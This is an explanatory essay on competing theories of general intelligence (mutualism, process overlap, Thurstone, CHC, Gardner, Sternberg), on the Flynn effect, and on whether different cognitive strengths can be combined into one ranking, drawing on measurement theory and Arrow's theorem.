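Here xᵢ is the child's current level on ability i, dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing, and aᵢ sets the pace of growth. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach on its own, which depends on biological constraints such as the size and speed of the brain systems involved. The first term describes growth without help, which starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the ability approaches Kᵢ. The second term adds up the help from every other ability j, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly j helps i. The values of Mᵢⱼ are the same for every child, but the limits Kᵢ differ from child to child.

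Growth ends when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ then gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The final level is the ability's own limit plus the help it gets. The pace of growth and the starting level have dropped out.

If vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.25, each ends up at the limit it would have on its own plus 0.25 times the other's final level. A child with a limit of 15 for both will end up at 20 for both, since 15 + 0.25 × 20 = 20. A second child has the same limit for reasoning but a limit of 18.75 for vocabulary. She ends up at 24 for vocabulary and 21 for reasoning, so she reasons better than the first child only because her vocabulary is better. If the two limits are independent and equally variable across many children, the final abilities will correlate at 0.47.

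Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, each with an independent limit. When the abilities did not help each other, the correlations between them were close to zero. When every ability helped every other with a strength of 0.05, the correlations were about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. A third simulation had no mutual help but gave each person correlated limits, as a believer in g might expect, and the results looked almost the same as in the second.

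With 16 abilities and a strength of 0.05, the solution is simple enough to write out:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) ÷ 1.05

The same sum appears in every ability, so the abilities correlate even though the limits don't. One person's sum may be high because of an exceptional memory, another's because of language, and a third's because they have no weak points.

The average limit in the simulation was 3 and the average ability grew to about 12, so three quarters of the final level came from other abilities. That is a lot of mutual help, given that psychologists usually find that training one skill does little for others. But each ability contributes only a little of it. Raising one limit by a point would raise that ability by 1.14 points and each of the others by only 0.19, so the model doesn't require large effects from training any single skill.

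Mutualism can also produce the clusters that Thomson's model lacks. When van der Maas and colleagues set how strongly abilities helped each other to 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between groups, they got four group factors with a general factor above them. Mutualism also explains the effects of brain damage better than Thomson's model does. Two abilities may correlate because one helped the other develop in childhood, and an adult could still lose one without losing the other.

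Gilles Gignac has been the theory's main critic. If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop, g should grow stronger during childhood. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, estimated the strength of g in 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. It rose only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of the increase may have occurred because the age groups took different numbers of tests.

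This is weaker evidence against mutualism than it first appears. In one of the 2006 simulations, with somewhat stronger mutual help between abilities, the general factor reached full strength before the abilities had grown much. The same may already have happened in the youngest children Gignac studied. Van der Maas and colleagues had said that a strong g factor in infancy would be a problem for their theory, so studying babies would be a better test.

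In 2016 Gignac raised a second objection: if particular abilities help each other, some should correlate more strongly than a single general factor can explain, but he found no such surplus in several data sets. Van der Maas and Kan responded in *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"* (2016) with simulations that they say show Gignac's main premise is wrong. In the formula above, there is no surplus when all the abilities help each other equally, because this produces a perfect one-factor pattern. A critic could still ask why abilities would help each other so equally in real children.

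### Process overlap theory: a bottleneck in attention

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway built on Thomson's model with process overlap theory, which gives a more detailed account of what the tests share. It divides mental processes into specific ones, such as verbal or spatial processes, and executive ones, which keep a person focused on a goal and shut out distractions. Most tests draw on some executive processes, so most tests correlate. Verbal tests also share verbal processes, so they correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests.

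Executive processes act as a bottleneck in this theory. To solve a spatial puzzle, a person has to succeed at both the executive part and the spatial part:

chance of solving = chance of passing the executive part × chance of passing the spatial part

Each chance depends on the sum of the person's relevant abilities, compared with the difficulty of the item. Within a part, a strong spatial process can make up for a weak one, but strength in one part can't make up for weakness in the other. If someone has only a 40% chance of staying on track through a puzzle, her chance of solving it is at most 40%, even with perfect spatial skills. The same limit applies to an equally demanding verbal item, even if her verbal skills are perfect. For someone with a 95% chance of staying on track, success depends mostly on the specific skills.

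So the theory predicts that different tests will correlate more strongly among people with low scores than among people with high scores. According to Kovacs and Conway (2019), researchers have found this pattern. They have also found that people's worst performances on a task are more closely related to g than their best ones, which makes sense if poor performances often come from lapses of attention. Spearman's model, in which a test has the same g loading for everybody, predicts neither result.

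The theory can also account for Jensen and Eysenck's point about digits. Repeating digits backwards draws on executive processes that repeating them in order mostly doesn't need, so the two tasks have less in common than they seem to.

Kovacs and Conway deny that executive processes are themselves a general ability, because there are several of them, they work largely independently, and no single one has to take part in every test. This position is coherent, but the theory is vague about what the processes are. Conway and colleagues admit that the original version treated the executive system as a black box. It will be hard to show that there are several processes instead of one until someone identifies them and measures them separately.

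### Thermometers and economic indexes

These theories all treat g as a result of the correlations rather than their cause. Psychologists call a variable reflective if it causes the measurements and formative if it is calculated from them. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the first kind with thermometers and the second with economic indexes.

Suppose someone reads a dozen imprecise thermometers in many places. The readings will correlate, and factor analysis will extract a factor that represents temperature. Temperature is a reflective variable because it causes the readings and exists whether or not anyone measures it. Removing one thermometer doesn't change what the others measure.

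An economic index is a formative variable. It is only a summary, like the inflation rate, and leaving out some of the companies it covers gives a different index. Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from things like income and education. On their view, saying that someone does well on mental tests because of her high g is as odd as saying that she has a high income because of her high socioeconomic status.

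The choice can change what researchers conclude from the same data. In 2018 Thomas Coyle and colleagues concluded that theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, was not much more than g. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, analysed data from 278 students who had taken two theory-of-mind tests and the mathematics, English and reading parts of a US college entrance exam. They first treated g as the cause of the exam scores, as Coyle had done, and then as an index built from them. The second analysis suggested that the connection between g and theory of mind depended on the language-based parts of the exam. This is plausible, since students choose the word that matches the emotion in a pair of eyes in one of the theory-of-mind tests and interpret short stories in the other.

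A formative g would not make IQ scores arbitrary or useless. Kovacs and Conway accept that sufficiently varied test batteries produce the same general factor, and they think such an index can be appropriate for predicting important life outcomes. But they reject using g to explain the performance it summarizes.

### What evidence could separate the models

Collecting more correlations of the usual kind probably won't settle the dispute. If all abilities help one another equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Thomson's model can also approximate Spearman's arbitrarily closely. Shalizi suggests a geometric test instead in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010, last updated in 2025). If one factor lies behind four tests, people's expected scores should fall along a straight line in a four-dimensional graph, whereas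 thousands of abilities could scatter them in any direction. But Spearman's model also gives each test its own specific factor, which would move people's scores off the line too, so it's unclear how well Shalizi's method would work.

Another approach is to look for g in the brain. Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. By 2017 they had combined mutualism with sampling and allowed some processes to be much more influential than others. In the combined model, working memory could correlate almost perfectly with g without being its only cause. This model is probably more realistic, but finding a variable that correlates perfectly with g would no longer refute it.

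Experiments that change one ability look more promising, because the theories predict different results. Suppose a training programme improves children's short-term memory. In Thomson's model, they should do better straight away on any test that uses the improved bonds, and on no others. Under mutualism, other abilities should improve later, as the children continue to develop. Process overlap theory predicts broad gains only if the training improves executive processes, and mainly for children whom those processes were holding back. If one general ability causes the correlations, raising it should improve scores on all the tests, especially those with the highest loadings.

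Researchers can also follow the same children over time and check whether gains in one ability come before gains in another. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times on associative learning (linking pieces of information) and on reasoning about new problems. They concluded in 2026 that the two abilities reinforced each other, as mutualism predicts. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a comment published later that year, used simulated reanalyses to argue that the data don't establish this mutual reinforcement.

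*Beyond Structure and Change*, also from 2026, creates difficulties for all sides. It reports that g robustly describes the abilities children have attained but does not by itself organize how an individual child's abilities change. The interactions between abilities varied with the stage of development, so under mutualism, how strongly abilities help one another would have to differ between children and over time. Process overlap theory would have to accommodate the finding that attention and executive control were not behind every change. At some stages the main bottleneck was the ability to combine several relationships at once.

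## The case that intelligence is several abilities

Thomson and van der Maas tried to explain where the general factor comes from. Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who wanted to count perseverance as part of intelligence, doubted that researchers should set out to find one. He thought they should first ask how many factors are needed to explain a set of correlations, and then see whether one of them is general.

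### Thurstone's seven abilities

In the spring of 1934, 240 volunteers took 57 tests that Thurstone and his colleagues had developed to cover many aspects of intelligence. His full analysis, published in 1938, described the scores with seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualization, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* (Kell and Lang, 2017) notes that these seven abilities were uncorrelated, which left no role for g.

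Thurstone chose in advance a method that kept abilities uncorrelated. In his short autobiography, *L. L. Thurstone*, he recalls that he already had a method that allowed them to correlate, but didn't use it because Thorndike and others had warned him that readers would find it completely unacceptable.

### Why the same correlations fit different factors

Thurstone had this choice because many different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations. Suppose vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.64, mazes and jigsaws also correlate at 0.64, and each verbal test correlates at 0.32 with each of the other two. One factor can't reproduce these figures, but two can, in more than one way:

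| Test | First description: general factor | First description: contrast factor | Second description: verbal factor | Second description: spatial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Reading | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Mazes | 0.69 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Jigsaws | 0.69 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

With two factors, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. For vocabulary and mazes, the first description gives 0.69 × 0.69 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.32, and the second gives 0.77 × 0.21 + 0.21 × 0.77 = 0.32. The two descriptions also give the same correlations for the other pairs.

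Psychologists call the step from one description to the other rotation. We can draw each test as an arrow on a graph, with its two loadings as coordinates. Rotation turns the axes, here by 45 degrees, and leaves the arrows where they are. The correlations don't change, because they depend only on the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, compared this to physics, where we can describe a push towards the north-east as one force or as a northward force and an eastward one, whichever is more convenient.

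Researchers therefore need some other reason to prefer one set of axes. The general factor is the best choice for a single number, because it accounts for 48% of the differences in scores on these four tests, compared with 32% for either the verbal or the spatial factor. Thurstone disliked the negative loadings that come with it, because he found it hard to say what a negative ability would be. He preferred "simple structure", in which each test depends on as few abilities as possible.

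The axes don't have to be at right angles, either. If we put one axis through the verbal tests and another through the spatial tests, each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own ability and zero on the other, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. Thurstone found a similar pattern in nine tests that W. P. Alexander had given in Glasgow. The five verbal tests formed one cluster and the four performance tests, such as mazes and picture completion, formed another. These clusters stay the same however we turn the axes, so they are better evidence of distinct abilities than the factors are, although the two clusters were positively correlated.

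Once Thurstone allowed his primary abilities to correlate, he could apply factor analysis to the abilities themselves, and one of the resulting factors seemed to agree very well with Spearman's g. Goodman's *Factorial Analysis of Thurstone's Seven Primary Abilities* also found a general factor among 170 first-year engineering students. Holzinger and Harman's *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses* (1938) had already reanalysed Thurstone's 57 tests with a method that combines a general factor with separate factors for groups of similar tests. The group factors closely matched Thurstone's abilities, so his data were compatible with both g and the separate abilities.

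A similar choice of method affects which ability appears to matter most at work. Researchers usually let g predict job performance first, and credit specific abilities only with whatever they add. In German data that Kell and Lang review, g accounted for 19% of the differences in performance on this method, and specific abilities added only 4.4%. A second method, which doesn't give g all the credit for what it shares with other abilities, ranked verbal comprehension above g. Among 4,039 US soldiers, it ranked spatial ability above g on two of three measures of performance. Kell and Lang consider both methods legitimate. The methods differ only in how they divide the credit among abilities, so an employer who uses all the scores doesn't need to choose between them.

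### Reasoning and knowledge over a lifetime

Changes with age are more direct evidence for separate abilities, because we can see them in the test scores without choosing any axes. In the early 1940s Raymond Cattell, who had studied under Spearman, proposed splitting general ability in two. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems, such as completing an unfamiliar pattern. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and skills, such as vocabulary. Donald Hebb had a similar idea at about the same time. According to the paper *Hebb and Cattell*, Cattell remembered both of them presenting their theories at the same meeting.

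*The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* (Kaufman, 2021) summarizes how the two abilities change when researchers compare people of all ages with young adults and adjust for education. The ability to quickly solve new problems peaks in the late 20s and falls by about five IQ points per decade from the mid-40s, while acquired knowledge keeps growing until about age 60. Kaufman considers even this division too simple, because processing speed peaks at about 16 and working memory declines less steeply than reasoning.

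An ordinary IQ score does not show these changes because it compares people with others of their own age. A woman could score 100 at both 25 and 80 even if her reasoning had become much worse. When people aged 75 to 90 are compared with young adults, their average scores for reasoning and speed fall between the mid-60s and the low 80s.

Knowledge keeps growing for 30 years after reasoning has peaked, which should not happen if performance depended on g alone. But declines in different abilities are related. In 2019 Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues combined studies that had followed the same adults over time, and found that about 60% of the variation in how much people changed was shared across abilities. Someone whose memory is declining unusually fast is probably losing speed and reasoning unusually fast too.

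### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

Cattell's student John Horn expanded the two abilities into a longer list, which closely resembled the middle level of Carroll's hierarchy. Psychologists now call the combined framework the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Kaufman describes a recent version with 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed.

Cattell, Horn and Carroll never agreed on a joint theory. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, recounts in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the name "Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory" with them in 1999, because people developing two different test batteries needed a common vocabulary. Horn regarded g as only a statistical abstraction. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, but conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". Cattell took a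 middle position, with several general capacities instead of one. Both Horn and Carroll were unhappy when people treated the label as a sign of agreement, and McGrew recommends speaking of Cattell–Horn–Carroll theories in the plural.

Most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give individually now draw on this framework. Many of its users put g at the top, above the broad abilities. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) did so in a model that treated 15 subtests as measures of five broad abilities, but it also analysed the same scores as a network without g. A psychologist can therefore use the broad abilities without accepting that g is their common cause.

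### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Factor analysis can't discover an ability that nobody has tested. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner argued that psychologists had defined intelligence too narrowly by relying on tests that suit people who are good with words and logic. He drew up eight criteria for recognizing a separate intelligence:

- Brain damage can destroy it or spare it in isolation.
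- Some people, such as savants and prodigies, have it to an exceptional degree.
- It has identifiable core operations, such as sensitivity to pitch in music.
- It develops along its own path, from novice to expert.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Experiments show that it works separately from other abilities.
- Psychological test scores support it.
- People can express it in a symbol system, such as writing or musical notation.

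Gardner did not require a candidate intelligence to meet all eight criteria, and he admitted that choosing between candidates was closer to artistic judgement than to scientific assessment. His original list contained linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily-kinesthetic intelligence, and two personal intelligences, one for understanding others and one for understanding oneself. He later added naturalist intelligence, for recognizing and classifying things like plants and animals.

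Only one of the criteria refers to test scores, so the positive manifold can't refute the theory by itself. But if the intelligences are largely independent, as Gardner claimed, good tests of them should correlate only weakly. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon checked this in *Beyond g* (2006) by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on a general factor. Tests that also depended on the senses, movement or personality, such as those of bodily skill, loaded less strongly.

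Gardner replied that many of the tests still relied on language and logic, even when they were meant to measure other abilities. That is a reasonable complaint about a written test of social skill, for instance, but until someone produces better tests, the theory lacks evidence that the abilities are independent. Holden and Tanenbaum, who are sympathetic to broader theories of intelligence, also find this one difficult to test. The results fit Gardner's theory best for bodily skill. His critics could accept that this skill is separate but call it a talent, and the disagreement would then be partly about what the word "intelligence" should cover.

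### Sternberg's three-part theory

Robert Sternberg's theory, first published in 1985, has three parts and covers how people use their intelligence as well as how they think. The componential part covers the mental processes people use to plan, solve problems and learn. The experiential part covers how well they handle novelty and how quickly they make a new task automatic. The practical part covers how they deal with their surroundings. For example, practical intelligence includes knowing whether to learn to get along with a bad boss, try to change how the office works, or find another job.

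Sternberg and colleagues measured practical intelligence by asking about tacit knowledge, which people need to succeed but are rarely formally taught. Among 45 managers on a leadership course, tacit knowledge correlated 0.61 with performance in simulated management tasks, compared with 0.38 for IQ. Sternberg and colleagues claimed that practical intelligence was distinct from g and predicted success at least as well.

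Linda Gottfredson objected in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003) that claims about practical intelligence rested on a few small studies, often of people from a narrow range of ability, and ignored a large literature on what g predicts. Sternberg answered that she had overlooked much of the research programme, which covered many occupations and cultures. In one study from the programme, 85 Kenyan children took a test on herbal medicines. Those who knew more tended to do worse on tests of vocabulary and school subjects.

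Gottfredson is right about the managers, since a sample of 45 people whom employers had already selected can't show that tacit knowledge generally predicts success better than IQ. The Kenyan result is more interesting because the correlation is negative. Sternberg and colleagues suggested that some families in the village valued traditional knowledge more than schooling, so their children spent their time learning different things. If so, the study shows how badly a school-based test can underestimate what a child has learned, but it doesn't establish that practical intelligence is a separate mental ability.

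### Brain damage and savants

In 1953, surgeons removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet his IQ was 112, eight points higher than before the operation. Savants show the opposite pattern, with one strong skill among severe difficulties. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who had learned more than 15 languages but couldn't live independently. His scores on tests of nonverbal intelligence ranged from 42 to 76.

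These cases show that an IQ score can miss a severe loss of ability or an exceptional talent. They are weaker evidence against g, because mechanisms that can fail separately may still vary together among healthy people. In Spearman's model, performance on each test also depends on an ability specific to that test, which an injury could damage without affecting g.

Some injuries also seem to impair many abilities at once. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and colleagues studied 241 people with damage to different parts of the brain and linked lower scores on g to damage in a network connecting the frontal and parietal lobes.

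### Hampshire's three components

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), Adam Hampshire and colleagues looked for separate abilities in healthy brains. They analysed the scores of 44,600 people on 12 online tests and found three components, for short-term memory, reasoning and verbal ability. They also scanned 16 people doing the tests and found that memory and reasoning tasks mainly activated different brain networks. They concluded that test scores correlate because most tests use more than one network, an explanation close to Thomson's.

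In 2014, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Beth Visser raised the old problem of rotation. They pointed out that Hampshire and colleagues had used a method that keeps the components uncorrelated, as Thurstone had in 1938. When Ashton and colleagues let the abilities correlate, a model with g at the top fitted the scores better. Richard Haier and colleagues objected that brain scans of 16 people were too few for such strong conclusions. Hampshire and colleagues defended their interpretation, but their very large online sample only makes the correlations more precise and doesn't determine where to put the axes. The scans do suggest that reasoning and memory use partly different parts of the brain, but this is also compatible with Carroll's hierarchy.

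### Rising scores: the Flynn effect

Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test, which hides the rise.

The gains were uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on a subtest that asks what two things, such as dogs and rabbits, have in common, but only about four points on vocabulary and two on arithmetic. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined data from 31 countries and found that fluid scores rose by 0.41 points per year and crystallized scores by 0.21.

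Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found in 2013 that gains in IQ scores across generations tended to be slightly smaller on tests with higher g loadings, with a correlation of −0.38. If a rise in g had caused the gains, they should have been largest on those tests. Flynn thought that modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical situations, but had improved their vocabulary and arithmetic much less.

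This is good evidence that abilities can change separately across a population, but it doesn't establish why some people do better than others within one generation. A defender of g can argue that g stayed roughly constant while people got better at particular kinds of question. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five data sets and found that in all of them, the tests did not measure the same abilities in the same way in the earlier and later groups. The 24 points therefore can't simply mean that children had become that much better at reasoning.

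Pluralists are right that abilities differ in kind, since reasoning and vocabulary change differently with age and have risen at different rates. But they have not shown that most mental abilities are independent. Two abilities typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, so a person who is above average on one has about a two-in-three chance of being above average on the other.

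## Whether different strengths can be put on one scale

Mental abilities correlate only moderately, so people often have different strengths, and anyone ranking people by intelligence has to decide how much each strength counts. The ordering claim is that even when two minds have different strengths, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent. More test scores won't settle whether this is true, because the answer depends on what the scores mean and how we may combine them.

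### Dominance and weights

Suppose three minds take tests of reasoning, language and memory, each marked out of 10. To get one number for each mind, we multiply each of its scores by a positive weight and add up the results. The weights add up to 1.

| Mind | Reasoning | Language | Memory | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
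| B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

A's total minus B's is 4 × (weight of reasoning − weight of language), so A ranks first if reasoning has the larger weight, and B ranks first if language does. We can't determine from the scores which weight should be larger. A translation agency would have a good reason to give language more weight, but it would then be ranking A and B as translators rather than by general intelligence.

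A and B both beat C by at least 1 point, whatever the weights. A's lead over C is 1 point plus 4 times the weight of reasoning, and B's is 1 point plus 4 times the weight of language.

One mind dominates another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. A and B each dominate C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The ordering claim requires a complete order, which ranks every pair.

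An unranked pair is not the same as a tie. If A and B were exactly equal, raising A's memory score from 4 to 4.1 would put A ahead. Under dominance, the pair would remain unranked because B is still better at language.

If the three abilities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen people would dominate the other 25% of the time. The figure rises to 50% if the abilities correlate at 0.5, which is roughly the average for people, and scores follow a bell curve. With ten abilities, it is 18% at the same correlation and 0.2% if the abilities are unrelated.

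Correlations between abilities also make the choice of weights less important. If the three abilities correlate at 0.5 and vary equally, the two sets of weights in the table would put about 92% of pairs of people in the same order. So the problem is fairly mild for most people, and worst for those with very uneven abilities. It could be much worse for minds whose abilities aren't correlated the way they usually are in humans.

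### Order, interval and ratio scales

Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each test, but a weighted total also depends on their sizes. Suppose the publisher of the language test relabels the top result, so that a 9 becomes a 6 and lower scores stay as they are. The three minds stay in the same order on that test, so A and B still dominate C. But with the second set of weights, B's total drops from 6.8 to 5.3, and A now has the highest total, 6.0, even though language counts most.

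Whether the publisher may do this depends on the type of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, distinguish three common types:

- On an ordinal scale, such as finishing positions in a race, only the order means anything. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original.
- On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, we can also compare differences. The unit and the zero are arbitrary, so the permitted relabellings are new = a × old + b, where a is positive.
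- On a ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, zero is a real zero and only the unit is arbitrary. The permitted relabellings are new = a × old.

IQ scores can't show that one person is twice as intelligent as another, because that comparison needs a ratio scale, which has a real zero, and IQ has none. Celsius has the same limitation. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Weight has a real zero, so a 20 kg sack is twice as heavy as a 10 kg sack in any unit.

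Even saying that two differences in intelligence are equal requires more than a ranking. The IQ formula makes the step from 100 to 115 equal to the step from 115 to 130 in standard deviations of test scores. It doesn't follow that both steps are equal increases in intelligence, or that intelligence comes in amounts at all.

### Michell's objection

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, accuses the psychologists who design and analyse mental tests of assuming that abilities are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. Michell says most of them don't notice they are making it. Many accept a 1946 definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and by that standard any scoring system is a measurement.

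The levels of an ability form an order if, of any two different levels, exactly one is higher, and if a is higher than c whenever a is higher than b and b is higher than c. For the ability to be a quantity, its levels must also add up. Two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod, which is why it makes sense to call one length double another. Michell grants that psychologists can sometimes explain why one test question takes more ability than another, but they have no theory of what would make the ability required exactly double.

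According to Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Binet said that his own scale did not measure intelligence and only classified children within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities. In a heterogeneous order, the steps between levels differ in kind. For example, a child might learn to count, then to add, then to do algebra. Each stage is higher than the last, but there may be no common unit for comparing the sizes of the steps.

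The main reply comes from item response theory, which models the chance that a person answers a particular question correctly. In the simplest version, due to Georg Rasch,

chance of success = ability ÷ (ability + difficulty)

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and someone with twice that ability has a 67% chance. Doubling a person's ability doubles their odds of success on every question, so "twice the ability" seems to have a definite meaning. The model's defenders add that when they check it against real answers, they also test its assumption that ability is a quantity.

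Michell gives little weight to good fit, because test designers usually throw out the questions that fit badly. Also, if we could remove all luck and distraction, people would answer every question up to their level and fail every harder one, and the results would only rank them. Paradoxically, then, the apparent quantity comes from the errors. A defender could answer that some of this unpredictability is part of how minds work and would remain even under perfect conditions. But that answer needs a psychological theory to support it, which is what Michell is asking for.

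A more direct test is possible. On a logarithmic scale, the Rasch model makes success depend on ability minus difficulty. Suppose Ann does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 1, and Ben does at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 2:

Ann − difficulty 2 ≥ Ben − difficulty 1

Ben − difficulty 3 ≥ Carl − difficulty 2

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides gives

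Ann − difficulty 3 ≥ Carl − difficulty 1

So Ann must do at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 1. This condition is called double cancellation. If people's true chances of success clearly broke it, ability and difficulty could not combine in this way. In a review of a book by Michell, Shalizi notes that the same theory applies to Spearman's model of test scores, and that psychologists have conspicuously failed to take up the problem.

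*Causal Rasch models* (2013) agrees with Michell about what measurement is but does not accept the diagnosis. It compares measuring reading ability to taking a temperature with a thermometer. Some narrow abilities may be quantities even if general intelligence is not.

Michell's case against "twice as intelligent" is strong, but it shows only that nobody has established that intelligence is a quantity. Michell also blames psychologists' wish to look scientific and their need for research money, which might explain the assumption but has no bearing on whether it's true. The objection doesn't affect many practical uses of IQ, since an employer who wants the top fifth of applicants only needs to rank them. It is a bigger problem for weighted totals. If the scores on each ability show only order, a publisher could reverse the ranking of two people with different strengths by changing the numbers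 assigned to the scores on one test, even while keeping those scores in the same order.

### Can we combine abilities without choosing weights?

One way to avoid weights is to let each ability vote. Suppose three minds, P, Q and R, finish in these orders:

| Ability | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | P | Q | R |
| Language | Q | R | P |
| Memory | R | P | Q |

Counting which of two minds is better at more abilities doesn't always produce a ranking. With three minds and three abilities, P can beat Q on two abilities, Q can beat R on two, and R can beat P on two, which leaves no consistent order.

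The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem is about combining people's preferences, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, we can put criteria in place of voters. With three or more minds, and only their order on each ability to go on, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of orders.
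- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- It ranks one mind above another if the first is ahead on every ability.
- No single ability always decides the result.
- How it ranks two minds depends only on how those two compare on each ability.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose three tests each rank four minds, A, B, C and D, and award 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. The first test ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If C and D then improve on the first test and both overtake B, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though neither A nor B has changed and each test still ranks the two in the same order.

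Arrow's rules use only rankings, but replacing rankings with interval scales doesn't by itself solve the problem. Leave out memory, on which A and B tie, and suppose A has 9 for reasoning and 5 for language, while B has 5 and 9. Let A+ be an improved A, with 10 and 6. If we relabel reasoning so that 9 becomes 10 and 5 stays the same, and relabel language so that 5 becomes 6 and 9 stays the same, A's scores become those of A+ while B's don't change. Interval scales permit both relabellings, so a rule that ignores relabelling has to rank A+ against B the same way it ranks A against B.

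Suppose the rule ranks A and B as equal. Then A+ and B are equal too, which makes A and A+ equal, although A+ is ahead on both abilities. So the rule must rank one of A and B above the other. If it ranks A higher, then by the same argument whoever is better at reasoning always ranks higher, however far behind they are in language. If it ranks B higher, whoever is better at language always does. To avoid this, we'd need to know how much reasoning makes up for a given loss of language, which is the weight we were trying to avoid choosing.

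Hedden and Nebel discuss a harder version of the problem, due to Anna Khmelnitskaya, in which the dimensions have different types of scale. Their examples include welfare and democracy, but intelligence could easily be another. Perhaps memory span has a ratio scale, reasoning has an interval scale, and originality can only be ranked. Khmelnitskaya's theorem keeps conditions like Arrow's and adds that tiny changes in the scores must not overturn a clear verdict. If abilities with different types of scale aren't comparable, the abilities that share one type of scale determine the overall ranking, and the others don't even break ties.

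### Ways out of the impossibility results

Each solution gives up one of the assumptions. The simplest is to use dominance alone and not require a ranking for every pair. This keeps A and B above C but leaves them unranked against each other, so it abandons the ordering claim. Another is to rank people by reasoning and use language only to break ties. This produces a complete order, but it is hard to believe that the slightest advantage in reasoning outweighs any advantage in language.

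We could also stop requiring the rule to work for every combination of orders. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) takes this approach to AI benchmarks. It studies when models can be arranged in a single order so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are, in either direction, from that metric's highest-ranked point. If the metrics fit this pattern and their number is odd, majority voting doesn't produce cycles. Whether real data have this structure is an empirical question. Among people, positive correlations between abilities make conflicting patterns rarer but don't rule them out.

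A fourth option is to grade every ability on one scale and take the middle grade. If a 5 in reasoning is the same grade as a 5 in language, A and B both have a middle grade of 5 and C has a 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that such a rule meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. IQ tests do something similar by treating one standard deviation above the average as equally good on every subtest. But two scores can be equally rare without showing equal intelligence. This scoring also needs a common comparison group, and it's unclear which group would be right for comparing a person with an AI model.

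Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the step about relabelling. A change from 9 to 10 can mean that someone has relabelled the same ability or that the ability has improved. A+ really is better than A, so a rule shouldn't have to treat them alike. To distinguish the two cases, Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with the amounts they stand for, such as 5 kg instead of 5. Many rules then meet the remaining conditions.

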